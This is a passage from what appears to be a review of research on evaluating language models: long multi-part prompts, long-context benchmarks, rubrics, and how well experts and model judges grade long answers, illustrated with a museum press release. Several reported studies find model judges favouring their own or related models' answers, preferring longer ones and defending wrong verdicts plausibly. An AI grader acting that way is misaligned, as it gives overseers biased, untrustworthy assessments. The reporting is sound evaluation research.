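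Most of the tests also leave out contradictions. Harada's team combined only compatible instructions, Zou's removed contradictory tasks, and ComplexIF's filter discards any task whose constraints can't all be met. This keeps the tests fair, but a nine-page style guide may well contradict itself, and the right response may be to point that out. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) found that growing tension between instructions is an important reason performance falls as developers add more. Tests without conflicts may therefore make models look better at long prompts than they are.

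The scores also give every constraint equal weight. A misspelt lender's name and a caption one word too long each count as one failure, though only the misspelt name would require an apology from the museum. A test that checks only the format can also miss a drop in the quality of the work. In an experiment by Mittal that Kutomanov describes, adding a format requirement to arithmetic problems cut one model's accuracy from 93% to 27%. Harada's team did check whether the Python programs worked, and found that style rules had little effect on this, so the harm depends on the model and the task.

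Low scores may also be out of date. *ComplexIF* came out in November 2026, but the newest Claude Opus model it tested was from February. Arize's results suggest that simple instructions have become much easier for models since 2025, and harder ones may have too.

Finally, most of these prompts give the model little source material. A model given the museum's dozen loan agreements could copy a lender's name exactly but take it from the wrong agreement.

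## Controlled tests of prompts with large amounts of material

A current model could easily accept all the museum's papers at once. If each loan agreement is 3,000 words long, the dozen agreements, the curator's notes and the style guide come to perhaps 60,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's context window, the most text it can take in at one time, is 1.05 million tokens, which *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) points out is longer than *War and Peace*.

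A model can accept a document and still overlook a clause in it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model's advertised context window from its usable one, which people can find only by measuring performance on the work they need done. In one of its examples, instructions given twenty turns earlier were still in a model's window but no longer appeared in its stated reasoning.

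### Finding one planted sentence

The first common test of long inputs, from 2023, is called needle in a haystack. The tester puts a sentence containing a fact into a long collection of unrelated essays and asks the model for that fact. The tester then repeats this with longer texts, and with the sentence in different places, to see whether the model can find information anywhere in its context window.

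Finding a planted sentence is a very small part of what the press officer needs. Once the model has found it, it can ignore everything else. The sentence often shares words with the question, so an ordinary text search might find it too. To list the dates the loan agreements disagree about, a model has to find many passages and compare them. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), the top models found a fact in a single document more than 90% of the time, but the best score on questions that required counting or comparing across documents was 80.8%.

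Researchers soon built broader tests. RULER, from 2024, has 13 types of tasks, including finding several planted items, tracking a variable as its value changes, and picking out the most frequent words. All 17 models in its original study had advertised context windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. The first LongBench, from the same period, used question answering, summarising and other tasks in English and Chinese. The models in those studies are long out of date, and both benchmarks now matter mainly because later ones build on them.

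A model can also find the right passage and still fail to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) put irrelevant essay text between the evidence and the question. Two small models still retrieved the evidence almost as well as before but solved far fewer problems, and much of the drop came within the first 7,000 tokens. The experiment shows that finding a passage and reasoning with it are separate abilities, though larger models may cope better with the added text.

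### What makes a long text hard

Length is only one source of difficulty. Jain and Velingker (2026) varied several others separately in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*. In most of their tests, the model received about 26,000 random strings of letters ("words") and had to find five in a row that met a condition. In the simpler version, each of the five words had to contain particular letters, while in the other, the five had to be in alphabetical order, so the model had to compare each word with the next.

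The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They asked for every matching sequence instead of any one, or for the longest alphabetical sequence instead of one with five words. They added decoys, such as eight sequences that were in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair, and either scattered these through the text or put them next to the right answer. The table gives results for the models at their high reasoning settings:

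| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular letters, find one sequence | 87% | 95% | 93% |
| Particular letters, find all | 99% | 93% | 59% |
| Particular letters, find all, with decoys | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| Alphabetical, find five words | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Alphabetical, find the longest | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Alphabetical, scattered decoys | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Alphabetical, decoys beside the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

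Each prompt had only one matching sequence, so "find one" and "find all" had the same answer. Gemini still did much worse on "find all", which required it to rule out other matches, as a model must when the press officer asks for every conflict between dates. Opus seems to have done better on "find all" only because it had refused to answer some of the "find one" prompts.

The near-zero scores exaggerate the models' weakness. Most failures happened because the model reached its output limit of 16,000 tokens, which included its reasoning. With a limit of 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic alphabetical task rose from 62% to 92%. It then fell to 10% when the researchers used shorter words, which fit 60,000 words into the same number of tokens. The number of things a model has to check can therefore matter more than the length of the text.

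Decoys also did less harm in word lists taken from real documents, where Opus fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. Loan agreements contain natural decoys, since a lender may use the same paragraph in two agreements and change only the date. Putting similar clauses side by side might help a model compare them. In the experiment, though, the cluster of decoys may have helped by showing the model where to look.

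*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to ordinary work. It distinguishes between recalling a fact, keeping track of something that changes, and learning a pattern from many examples. Keeping track matters if, for example, a loan agreement sets a return date, an amendment moves it, and a later email moves it again. A model that misses one change gets the wrong date, even if it can quote all three documents.

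On inputs of 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and three other commercial models were almost perfect at recall. But when they had to follow balls under moving cups, coins moving between piles, or orders in a market, they were often no better than a simple guess. The researchers told the models not to use code, which would have made these puzzles easy. That restriction is reasonable, because no short program could interpret a chain of emails about a loan. The scores for learning patterns are harder to interpret, because some of those tasks involve predicting market prices and nobody knows how predictable the prices were.

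### Giving the model less to read

If models use long texts poorly, a larger context window may not be the best solution. Belcak's team tested whether models need so much text in the window at all. They distinguish long inputs, such as a set of contracts, from long histories, which grow as an agent works because every command and result stays in the conversation.

To test long histories, the researchers used six benchmarks of programming, command-line work, research on Wikipedia, customer service and the use of software tools. Whenever the conversation reached a set length, the model started a new one with only the original task and a summary of its progress, much as Codex does. This is called compaction. The tightest limits were 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark.

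Belcak and colleagues found that accuracy changed little across 22 combinations of benchmark and limit, by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, accuracy always fell on the Wikipedia benchmark, though never by more than four points. Each answer in that benchmark combines facts from two to fifteen articles, which makes it the task most like comparing loan agreements. Some smaller models did much worse. Qwen 3 Coder Next solved 53% of one set of programming tasks with its full history and 3.6% with the tightest limit.

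These results are better than OpenAI's finding in 2025 that Codex got worse with each summary. The models are newer, and the researchers designed the summaries to keep what the remaining work would need. But the benchmarks mostly involve an agent working alone, and the researchers warn that when a person keeps giving feedback, compaction can lose their earlier preferences. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies this loss of what it calls "side constraints". In Belcak's system, a rule in the officer's original request would survive because every new conversation repeats the request, but a rule on page six of the style guide would survive only if the model put it in the summary or looked it up again.

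For long inputs, the researchers saved the documents as files and let the model search them and read short passages. They compared this with putting the whole text in the prompt, using seven benchmarks. The table shows five of them, with conversations limited to 16,000 tokens when the model searched:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.5, whole text | Opus 4.5, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, whole text | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching |
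|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, multiple-choice questions | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| AA-LCR, reasoning across documents | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
| LOONG, perfect answers about reports, cases or papers | 38.9% | 53.4% | 44.4% | 51.9% |
| Counting-Stars, all 32 scattered numbers right | 65.1% | 81.2% | 76.6% | 81.2% |
| RULER, share of the required answers found | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |

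On the original planted-sentence test, searching raised both models to 100%, probably because the question and the hidden sentence shared words.

On these benchmarks, searching the text was clearly a good substitute for reading all of it, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage. The RULER texts were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, too long for Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. They fit in GPT-5.6 Sol's window, but Belcak's whole-text score for that model looks unusually low, given that Yen's team found its recall almost perfect on 512,000-token inputs, using parts of RULER and another benchmark.

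The searching models also did more work on each question. On LOONG, Opus wrote about 190 tokens per question when it received the whole text and more than 3,000 when it searched. On LongBench v2, it wrote about the same amount either way, and its accuracy hardly changed. Some of the gains elsewhere may therefore have come from extra reasoning. The results still support the narrower conclusion that a model can answer most such questions without having the whole text in its context window.

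### Learning rules from the material

Searching is less useful when a model has to understand a whole set of rules before it can begin. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with material that models could not have learned in training. Experts invented some of it, such as a legal system for a fictional country, and produced the rest by altering existing facts or using obscure and very recent sources. The benchmark has 500 sets of material with up to twelve tasks each, and the average prompt is about 10,000 tokens long. Without the material, one model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

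In one task, the material is a manual for controlling delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and tells the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command and offered an alternative. The refusal might have impressed someone who had not read the manual, but the alternative left out the airspace request that the manual requires and did not fill in which drone to send or where. The response met two of the four criteria.

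An answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task, and the average task has 16.6. GPT-5.1 solved the most tasks of the ten models, at 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1%. GPT-5.2, though newer, solved only 18.1%. By the product rule, GPT-5.1 could get its score while meeting each criterion about 92% of the time. But every model ignored something in the material in more than half of its failed answers and misapplied something in at least 60% of them. Many answers did both.

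*CL-bench Life* applies the same strict scoring to everyday material. One task supplies a long group chat about a book club dinner and asks for the final date and place, who is coming, and whether the plan suits everyone. GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 19.3%. Success did not depend strongly on the length of the material. In group chats, models often mixed up the participants. *CLBench-V* (2026) adds images, and the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1.

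*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods for handling the material in *CL-bench* and found limited gains over putting it all in the prompt. All these scores are for models that companies have since replaced, so current models may do better.

### One question or ten tasks

Most tests with long inputs have short questions. For the museum's papers, such a question might be "When must we return the bronze lamp?" The answer depends on one clause in one agreement, and perhaps an amendment. The model can search for "lamp", read half a page and ignore the rest.

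The officer could instead give the model the same papers and ten tasks:

1. Write the press release.
2. Write captions for the ten main objects.
3. Make a table of lenders.
4. List the dates on which the documents disagree.
5. Add up the insurance values.
6. List the objects that visitors may not photograph.
7. Find any loan that ends before the exhibition closes.
8. Give the light limit for each object.
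9. Draft a letter of thanks to each lender.
10. Check the credit lines against the agreements.

The amount of material hasn't changed, but each task needs different passages, and together the tasks need nearly all of the material, so searching saves much less reading. Searching can also miss things. For example, a lender may ask for an object back "three weeks after closing" without writing the date. A correct answer to the question about the lamp is therefore little evidence of how well a model would handle this request.

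Putting ten tasks in one prompt can also make each one harder. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) collected problems that a model had solved three times out of three when each was given alone, then combined them without changing their wording. With ten science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy on each question fell by about 7 percentage points. If each answer were right 93% of the time, the product rule would give a 48% chance of getting all ten right.

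The models seem to have divided their effort too thinly. With $k$ tasks in a prompt, the reasoning a model spent on each one shrank, in the median case, to about

$$k^{-0.54}$$

of what it spent on that task alone, or 29% for ten tasks. Opus 5 cut back much less than this, writing 18% less per task with six tasks. Easy tasks survived the cut, while those that needed long reasoning failed most often. This suggests that the officer should ask for the date conflicts in a separate prompt and could safely keep the simpler tasks together. But the tasks in this experiment were short and came with no documents, so it doesn't show what happens when ten tasks share a large amount of material.

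Benchmarks have begun to combine these difficulties. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes LIFBench, a 2024 benchmark that tested instructions on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Its tasks, however, were mostly finding, extracting and formatting information. *CL-bench* has many tasks for the same material but grades each one separately. About half of the tasks come one after another in a conversation.

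*MKA* (2026) is closer to the museum's request. It has 200 professional tasks, with an average of 71 criteria each. In one, an agent assesses a city's potential for rooftop solar power from nine files of maps and tables. For nearly every criterion, an expert has explained the right answer and noted its source in the material, so a grader doesn't have to search for the evidence. But each task mainly involves producing one document or other piece of work.

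*DeliverBench* (2026) combines many tasks, many requirements and a large amount of material. Its 11 projects, in fields such as finance, medicine and law, contain 150 subtasks and 661 input files, and require 111 finished files. The projects average about 14 subtasks and 60 input files each. Of the 4,313 criteria, 313 check whether the files agree with each other, just as the museum's captions would have to agree with its table of lenders. New information arrives during a project, and the agent must update all the work it affects.

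*DeliverBench* differs from a multi-part prompt mainly because it spreads the work over stages. It tests whether an agent can manage a changing project, whereas the press officer asks for everything at once. It also has only 11 projects. If criteria from the same project are as strongly related as the results Qiu measured, the 4,313 criteria provide as much information as 15 to 280 independent ones. None of these benchmarks tests a single prompt with ten separate tasks, dozens of constraints and a large shared set of documents.

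### What an answer leaves out

An officer who hasn't read the documents can check only the conflicts a model lists, so an incomplete list can look better than a complete one. Suppose the museum's documents disagree about ten dates. One model lists six of the conflicts and nothing else. Another lists all ten, plus two that aren't real. If the officer looks up every listed item, they will find that the first list is 100% correct and the second is 83% correct. The officer will probably prefer the first, although its four omissions could cause far more trouble than two false alarms.

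*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, includes 39 tasks in which one criterion requires every item in a set and another forbids any extra item. The two models would each fail a different criterion, so a tester could see how they differ. But someone first had to work out the complete set from the workbook.

The officer can roughly estimate how many conflicts are missing by comparing two models' lists. Suppose one model finds eight real conflicts, the other finds six, and four appear on both lists, so they have found ten in total. If the models miss conflicts independently, the likely total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12, so about two are probably missing from both lists. But a conflict that is hard for one model to find is probably hard for the other too, so the true number missing is likely to be higher.

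## How reliably experts and models grade long answers

The museum could grade one of its tasks against a complete list of the date conflicts, but nobody can write an answer key for the press release. Two good press officers would open with different objects and use different parts of the curator's notes, so someone has to judge whether a model's version is good. The same is true of research reports, business plans and most other long answers.

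Researchers usually treat an expert's verdict as the standard and measure model judges by how often they match it, which makes sense only if the experts are reliable.

### Specialists looking for errors

Deep research agents are AI systems that search for sources, read them and write a long report with citations. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists can spot false claims in such reports. Each specialist had PhD-level training and had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the field as first author. They each proposed six research questions, looked at the AI-written reports on them, and kept the three they felt most confident about. They then judged about 40 sentences per report against the scientific literature. They knew that some sentences were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

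The researchers made most of the hidden tests by planting an error in a real sentence from a report. They modelled these errors on mistakes that AI systems make, such as crediting a finding to the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualifier so that a narrow result sounds general. This takes much less expertise than checking an arbitrary sentence, because the researchers only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence wrong. For the other tests, they chose narrow claims with a citation, such as a single statistic, and confirmed that the source supported them.

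The specialists got 87 of the 143 hidden tests right, or 60.8%. Someone who rejected every sentence without reading it would have scored 84%, because 120 of the tests were planted errors. Only the other 23 were true sentences, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes, and possibly all of them, were planted errors they accepted.

Among the other sentences in the test set, only 27% lacked support. If the specialists accepted every true sentence and missed 56 of the 120 planted errors, and if natural errors are equally hard to spot, they would be right about 87% of those sentences. The experiment therefore shows that the specialists overlooked between 28% and 47% of the planted errors in subjects on which they had published, not that experts are wrong about 40% of what they read. Judging by the number of reports, only five specialists took part, so other experts might do noticeably better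 or worse.

Accuracy rose when an AI agent checked the specialists' work. The agent searched the literature and gave its own verdict on each sentence, with evidence. Where it disagreed with the existing label, the specialist compared the two arguments and decided which was stronger. Over three rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9%.

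In the first of these rounds, the agent was right and the specialist wrong on 40 of the hidden tests, and the specialist changed the label on 32 of them. On another 23, the agent was wrong and the specialist right, and the specialist kept the original label on 19. Both were wrong on 16 more, and none of those mistakes were corrected, presumably because only disagreements went back to the specialist.

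People seem to be much better at choosing between two arguments than at finding an error unprompted. But no group of specialists took a second look without the agent's evidence, so part of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the doubtful sentences. Even if so, the agent was useful for identifying those sentences. The three extra rounds took about a third of the total expert time.

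### Experts choosing between whole reports

Experts have more room to disagree when they judge a whole report than when they judge whether a factual claim is true. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected judgements on 5,651 pairs of research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Three people from a group of 16, all with at least a master's degree, compared each pair and chose the report they preferred overall. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs.

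Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so after the correction for chance the kappa is

$$\kappa=\frac{0.714-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.428$$

The experts covered about 43% of the distance from coin tossing to perfect agreement, which statisticians conventionally call moderate.

Kappa doesn't say how often an expert is right, but a rough conversion is possible. Suppose that one report in each pair really is better, that every expert picks it with the same probability $q$, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

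$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.714$$

which gives $q\approx0.83$. On these assumptions, one expert picks the worse report about one time in six, while the majority of three does so about one time in twelve. The same figures could also arise if the experts were never careless and simply wanted different things from a report.

Lv and colleagues describe 71.4% as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these judgements. That seems too pessimistic, because they compare the model with the majority verdict. The majority verdict is steadier than any single expert's, so a good model could match it more often than two experts match each other.

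The pairs were also harder to judge than most, because the researchers kept only the two best reports for each question. Agreement was highest on law (a kappa of 0.50) and on science and technology (0.48), and lowest on the arts (0.35) and daily life (0.37), where less can be looked up.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) found that experts ranking computer science reports agreed only 55% of the time. They allowed ties and counted it as a disagreement when one expert chose a tie and another had a preference, so the two percentages are not comparable. The experts also scored separate qualities of each report. One expert's preferences mostly followed relevance and completeness, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. At least some of the disagreement therefore comes from different priorities, which more careful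 reading would not remove.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. A judge scores a point by choosing the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on their scores, and the benchmark uses only judgements in which they reported strong confidence. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers agree with the benchmark's choices only 77% of the time.

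Baig and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could take over safety research, which would require models to judge ideas that nobody can easily check. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the score is barely distinguishable from chance. The benchmark records only which proposals researchers liked, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded.

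### Grading with a rubric

A rubric replaces the question "is this answer good?" with many smaller ones. For the museum's request, the procedure might go like this:

1. The press officer splits a good answer into separate items, such as "lists every date conflict" and "gives each lender's name as it appears in the agreement".
2. A grader reads the answer and labels each item as met or not met.
3. The officer gives each item a weight, preferably before anyone sees an answer.
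4. A program adds up the weights of the items that the answer met and divides by the total.

If $v_k$ is 1 when the answer meets item $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the item's weight, the score is

$$S=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for the date conflicts, 4 for the lenders' names, 2 for keeping the press release under 300 words and 1 for its tone. An answer that fails only on the date conflicts scores 7 out of 12, or 58%, and one that fails only on tone scores 92%. With equal weights, both would score 75%.

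The rubric shows where judgement enters each of these steps, but doesn't remove it. The choice of items seems to matter most. When Lv and colleagues scored every report with the same general rubric, written by people, the scores matched the experts' preference in 48.8% of pairs, no better than chance. Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote for each question reached 60.8%, but GPT-5 did almost as well (60.3%) when it scored the reports without a rubric, so splitting the judgement into items apparently did little by itself to bring it closer to the experts' view. The best result, 65.7%, came from rubrics written by a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the experts' choices. The test used roughly 565 pairs, so each figure could be off by about four points.

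In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined the labelling step. Their benchmark has 144 research questions, each with about 300 rubric items. A typical item requires the report to cover a particular relationship between two subjects. The researchers' software found these relationships by following links in Wikipedia. They compared labels from three model judges with labels that people had reviewed, on 3,695 items from 12 reports.

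For each label, their measure, macro-F1, combines the fraction of the judge's uses of the label that were correct with the fraction of items deserving the label that received it. It then averages the results equally across labels, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the most common one. A perfect judge would score 1.

| Model judge | Met or not met | With "partially met" as a third label |
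|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

Every judge agreed less with people when it could also choose "partially met", so the researchers count partly met items as not met. This makes the grades more consistent but loses information, since a table with 19 of 20 lenders would score the same as no table. The items in DRBench Pro are among the easiest kinds to grade, because the judge only has to check whether the report covers something. Agreement on whether a press release is "warm without gushing" would probably be much lower.

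The way a program adds up the labels can matter as much as the labels. Three experts rated 72 of the reports from 1 to 10 for overall quality. The share of items met had a rank correlation of 0.60 with their ratings. The benchmark's formula, which gives extra credit to reports that follow a chain of related facts without gaps, had a correlation of 0.83 using the same labels. These encyclopaedic reports covered only 12 questions, and the formula may not suit a set of captions.

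Who writes the rubric also matters. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and the rubric items, and Claude Opus 5 came first. When the researchers had another company's model, Kimi K2.6, rebuild ten of the cases from scratch, Opus 5 still led, but its average fell from 57% to 40% and its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten cases are too few to show how much of the original lead came from using a related model's rubric, but they do show that a score of 57% means little unless the reader knows which rubric produced it.

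### Whether a model judge grades like a specialist

Hwang and colleagues asked which kind of expert a model judge resembles. They studied a benchmark in which Gemini 2.5 Flash grades computer science reports for completeness, relevance and two aspects of their citations. "Near-experts" judged reports on questions in or close to their field, while "deep experts" judged reports on questions they had written themselves about topics they knew intimately, usually from their own research.

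The judge's overall scores matched near-experts' preferences in 65% of comparisons and deep experts' in 57%. The researchers conclude that a model judge can substitute for a researcher with general knowledge of the field but not for a specialist. On relevance, however, the judge matched deep experts more often (55%) than near-experts (43%). When the researchers showed people the judge's reasons for disagreeing with them about relevance, near-experts were more likely to defer to the judge, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion.

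The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Near-experts made only 60 comparisons and deep experts only 75, and the two groups together had just five people, so chance could easily produce gaps of eight or even eleven points. The groups also graded different questions, and the researchers had to replace one of the competing systems between the two parts.

Changing what the experts were asked made a larger difference. The judge's completeness scores matched the experts' overall preferences in only 25% of comparisons. When experts rated completeness separately, the match rose to about 60% in both groups. A test of whether a model judge can recognise a complete answer should therefore ask people which answer is more complete, rather than which one they prefer.

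Good expert grading is also slow. Experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, and 90 minutes when they also scored the separate qualities. Researchers use model judges mainly because expert grading takes this long.

### Model judges on long answers

Most tests of model judges use answers of a few hundred tokens. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) used answers that averaged 9,250 tokens, including research reports, scientific surveys, stories and medical reviews. They compared experts' verdicts with those of seven models, one of which was run in two modes. Each judge worked with no help, with a rubric, with reference material such as an expert's answer, or with both.

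Across all these combinations, the judges agreed with the experts 56.4% of the time on average. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with reference material, reached 67.4%. Guessing would give about 50% on a simple choice between two answers. This comparison is slightly unfair to the judges, because on some tasks they also had to predict ties exactly. The researchers also counted refusals to grade and inputs too long for a judge's context window as mistakes.

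A rubric helped on some tasks and hurt on others. These are averages over the judges:

| What the judge graded | No help | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Plain-text research reports in Chinese | 55% | 71% |
| Research reports as formatted documents | 42% | 48% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58% | 49% |
| Insight in medical reviews | 52% | 48% |

The survey and medical sets are small, so the drops there may be partly due to chance. Still, a rubric that raises agreement by 16 points on one kind of report does not necessarily raise it on another. Reference material helped most when judges had something definite to check. Having the right answer raised their accuracy from 55% to 82% when they had to decide whether the final answer of a long chain of reasoning was correct.

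Length alone did not explain the failures, since on some tasks the judges did no worse with longer answers. One failure resembled the mistakes people make when judging by impression. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long, mostly about simulating fields in general, with only a few sentences on the orientation problem. Experts scored it 5.87 out of 10, while Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26.

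The order of the answers also influenced some judges. Chen and colleagues swapped the two answers in each pair and counted how often a judge chose the same position again, thereby reversing its verdict. On the medical reviews, GPT-5.2 did so in 56% of pairs and Kimi K2.6 in 23%. Showing every pair in both orders, as Itzhak's team did, catches this bias, but a judge that reverses its verdict half the time then provides little useful information.

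### Length and family resemblance

Another bias, toward longer answers, is harder to catch. The longer answer is often better, so a judge's choices have to be checked against people's choices on the same pairs. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. People chose the longer answer 60.2% of the time, and the judges chose it 64.9% of the time.

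The average understates the gap between judges and people when answers differ greatly in length. On overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer equally often when the two answers were close in length. When one was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it 9 points more often than people did. A museum that used such a judge to choose between a short answer and a rambling one would be in the second situation. The longer answers also differed in content, so the study can't show that the judges were responding to length itself.

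The researchers then looked at judges grading their own answers or those of another model in the same family (the same company's line of models). In nine of twelve such pairings, the judge favoured the answers by 5 to 11 points more than other judges and people did. GPT-5, for example, favoured GPT-4's answers by 11 points. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10 points and marked GPT-4's down by 7, and one Llama model slightly disfavoured its own. So the bias is common, but a shared maker doesn't reliably predict it. It was strongest on overall quality and naturalness, the two most subjective criteria, and weakest on safety.

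*PRIMEAPE* also casts doubt on an obvious way to improve a judge, which is to ask about each criterion separately and ask for explanations. This lowered the judges' scores by 3 points on average compared with asking about all five criteria at once, also with explanations. The answers in the study were short, about 200 words, and all twelve judges are now well behind the best models. One person labelled each pair before someone else reviewed it, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be the annotator's.

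Judges also differ in how strict they are. *ComplexIF* compared three model judges on the same answers. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average and by up to 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 of the 14 models their highest scores, and GPT-5.5 gave 13 of them their lowest. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.97 between judges.

A judge's strictness does no harm when someone is choosing between two models, as long as the judge is equally strict with both. But strictness matters when there is a pass mark. If the museum had required a model to complete at least 70% of test requests, it might have accepted a model under one judge and rejected the same model under another.

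### When judges agree with each other

Agreement between graders is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that they make different mistakes, which is why the calculation for the three experts had to assume independence. The stable rankings therefore don't show that the three judges are accurate, since the rankings would be just as stable if all three liked long answers.

The judges in *PRIMEAPE* clearly don't make independent errors. The five best had an average kappa of 0.46 with each other but only 0.28 with people. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong on the same comparison 69% of the time, against an overall error rate of 38%. Their majority vote did slightly worse than the best single judge, whereas three independent experts would have halved the error rate by voting. Judges from the same model family agreed only about as much as judges from different ones, so family alone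 doesn't explain the overlap.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Graders read a research question in astronomy and the abstracts of papers published after it was written, and decided whether later research had answered the question, partly addressed it, raised it again without settling it, or ignored it. On 90 questions, the two human graders had a kappa of 0.17, barely above chance. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label 67 times, for a kappa of 0.60, but each had a kappa of only 0.21 with the professional human grader.

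A researcher who compared only the two models would have thought the grading was fairly reliable. The models might even be right and the people wrong, but the models' agreement with each other can't show that. Mao thinks the problem was the categories, which don't define how much progress counts as an answer. Two models with similar training could easily use the same unstated cut-off consistently, even if an astronomer would choose a different one.

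Models can also agree because they take the same shortcut. The highest kappa in the study, 0.71, was between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. One of them used the label "answered" twice in 90 questions and the other four times, while GPT-4.1 used it 25 times. Much of the agreement between GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo probably came from avoiding that label.

The human result also needs caution because it rests on two graders. One was a professional team, and the other was a non-expert who had built one of the systems under test but didn't know which system had written which question. A kappa from one such pair is weak evidence of how well astronomers would agree.

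A sensible explanation also doesn't show that a judge is right, since a judge can defend a wrong verdict coherently. In *PRIMEAPE*, people read judges' explanations for verdicts that human annotators had rejected. In 87% of cases, the readers could tell from the explanation which verdict the judge had given, and in only 2% the explanation pointed to the annotators' choice instead.

A better check uses cases where the right verdict is known beforehand. Mao paired the same 90 questions with abstracts from other questions, so nearly all the questions should have counted as ignored. The main judge, GPT-4.1, found some later progress on 67 questions with the right abstracts and on 18 with the wrong ones. The judge therefore responds to the evidence but is too generous, and neither conclusion depends on anyone agreeing with it. The planted errors in *DeepFact* work the same way. The museum could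 take an answer it has fully checked, delete one date conflict, misspell one lender, and see whether the judge lowers the scores for the affected items.

### What a rubric can and cannot catch

Rubrics are most useful for catching omissions. If the rubric lists all ten date conflicts, the grader has to look for each one, and an answer that lists six scores six. Rubrics can also make vague standards more specific. The raters at Fraunhofer who couldn't decide what "honest" meant would have had less trouble with "every figure in the text appears on the source page". Whoever writes the item has to decide what the word means, and if two people would write it differently, they find out before they start grading.

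But if the press officer found only eight conflicts while writing the rubric, a model that lists all ten gets no credit for the other two. A strict item against extra entries would even penalise it for including them. *DeepFact* suggests that such gaps will be common, since specialists overlooked many errors in their own fields. It also suggests letting a model present evidence against the rubric and having a person decide. The rubric then keeps changing, so everyone has to regrade older answers before comparing scores.

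An error that no item covers doesn't lower the score. A press release could meet every requirement on length, spelling, names and tone and still falsely claim that the bronze lamp once belonged to Napoleon. A general item such as "contains no false statements" would cover this, but it would require the same open-ended search for errors that the specialists did badly. Adding more specific items helps, but each one gives the grader another chance to make a mistake.

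Rubrics are also poor at catching problems in how the parts of an answer fit together. Ten captions could each meet all their rubric items while four of them tell the same anecdote. A visitor would notice the repetition at once, but a grader who checks one caption at a time might not. Someone could add a rubric item for each such problem after seeing it, but a person still has to read the whole answer and say what seems wrong to find faults that nobody has thought of yet.

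## Reviews of benchmarks, and the steps of building a test for one multi-part prompt

A museum that tests a model on last spring's press release wants to know how the model will handle next spring's. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, makes the general point that people almost never care about the particular questions in a test. They report the score because they expect it to hold for other questions.

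Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A maths test written in difficult English has low construct validity if pupils fail because they can't understand the questions.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

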